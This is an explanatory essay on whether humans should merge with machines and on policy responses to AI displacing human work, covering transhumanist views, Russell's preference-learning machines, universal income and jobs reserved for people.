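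According to The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, humanity would become extinct if engineers could build intelligent machines and copy human minds into them. This would happen through some mix of people turning themselves into machines and people losing out to machines, although some people might survive in something like a zoo.

Torres's charge applies to a world in which nobody has a living body any more, and it fits other mergers much less well. Altman also counts electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging. Torres reasonably dismisses the chatbot version as not really a merge, but a person with electrodes in her brain is plainly still a member of *Homo sapiens*.

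Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, reply that species membership is not what matters. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, much of which Bostrom wrote, says that being humane is more important than being human. In his *Letter from Utopia*, a posthuman tells a living person that it is a future phase of them, "like the full moon that follows a waxing crescent". On this view, a species could disappear without anybody dying, if all its members lived on in another form with their memories and concerns.

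The reply is right that "extinction" covers two very different events, and it shows that a merger need not be a catastrophe if the people who merge really do live on. But philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. People who refused to merge might also lose everything without living on, so Torres's worry about them would remain even if every upload succeeded perfectly.

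Bostrom's 2004 paper also raises a problem for the reply. If what matters is that human values continue, then merging is worthwhile only if those values can survive afterward. Bostrom argued that open competition among modifiable minds would eliminate whatever gave no competitive advantage. People who merged in order to compete would be entering that competition, and they could rely on the continuity that transhumanists promise only if somebody limited the competition.

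### Sparing people the race

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether merging brains with machines is the best future available, even if the technology works. If people need brain surgery merely to survive a threat from their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". This tentative criticism applies to the argument that people have no choice but to merge with machines. It doesn't count against someone who wants an implant to cure paralysis or out of curiosity.

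Russell thinks people build AI the wrong way. Engineers give a machine an objective, and it pursues that objective even if they forgot to mention something important. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from how people behave. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. People would not need to match its abilities to be safe from it. The proposal does less to protect their wages, because an obedient machine can still replace workers.

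People would have to rely on laws and agreements for that. There are roughly three kinds, which limit AI itself, provide income that does not come from work, or reserve jobs for people.

Limiting AI would address the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, but no government has adopted one. Laws so far require much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not limit their models' capabilities. Torres, who thinks the race threatens the species, calls for boycotts, protests and pressure on elected leaders to stop it.

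Bostrom doubted that piecemeal restraint could last, because a group that protected play and leisure would fall behind one that did not. He thought only a worldwide order, such as a world government or a set of well-enforced treaties, could control the direction of evolution. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) gives a partial answer with a computer model of groups of people who use generative AI either lightly or as a substitute for their own efforts. Substitution helps at first, but it crowds out slow, exploratory work and leaves the whole group with less variety to build on. When groups compete, those that use AI lightly can come out ahead.

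This happened in the model only when the boundaries between groups were strong and light use of AI did not reduce variety much. Countries trade, copy one another and let people move, so real boundaries are often weak. The model also concerns AI that draws on human culture, and a country whose AI could make discoveries without human help would have less reason to protect human variety. The model shows that restraint is not always a losing strategy, but it doesn't show that restraint wins against advanced AI.

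Income from outside work would let people lose the competition without becoming poor. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60, roughly the American share. AI then makes the economy ten times larger while total wages stay at 60, the lowest level consistent with Restrepo's proof. A 10% tax on the other 940 units would raise 94, more than all wages combined. The average worker would have to become more than two and a half times as productive to gain as much from enhancement. If the economy grew tenfold again, the same tax would raise 994, while the enhanced workers' wages would stay the same. These figures ignore any investment the tax might drive away, but the gap is large.

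Governments have tried such payments only on a small scale. Ireland made its basic income for artists permanent in 2026, and pays about 2,000 of them €325 a week whether or not their work sells. Bostrom similarly suggested that a society could change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing some activities and subsidising others. The Irish scheme subsidises an activity that Restrepo lists as supplementary, without requiring the artists to outcompete anyone.

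The weak point is that governments have to impose the tax, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will care less about citizens as they need them less. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and neglect their people. Norway avoided that fate and owns a large public oil fund, but it was already a firm democracy when it found oil in 1969. Its example suggests that people would do better to secure a share of AI's income while employers and governments still need their work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

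Reserving jobs for people is an older practice than it may seem. A jury could probably reach some verdicts faster with software, but the law gives the decision to citizens. In January 2026, Illinois began requiring a human to teach every community college course, though teachers may use AI to help. Computers have been far stronger at chess than any person for about two decades, yet people still play in and follow human tournaments, where consulting a computer is cheating. Chess players kept their game by refusing to compete with computers and by forbidding each other to combine their abilities with a computer's.

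Such rules do little harm in a chess tournament and much more in a hospital. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Few parents would, and a law that forced them to could not last. Protected roles make the most sense where a human presence is part of what people want, or where they need someone to hold responsible, as in a court. Protected roles also leave people competing with each other. If the law reserved accounting for humans, Ana and Bea would still feel pressure to get implants unless the law also banned them, as chess bans computer help.

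The measures also differ in how much agreement they need between countries. One country can pay its artists or require human teachers on its own, and at worst its economy would grow more slowly than its neighbours'. A limit on AI works only if rivals accept it too, because a country that held back alone would still face the systems that others built.
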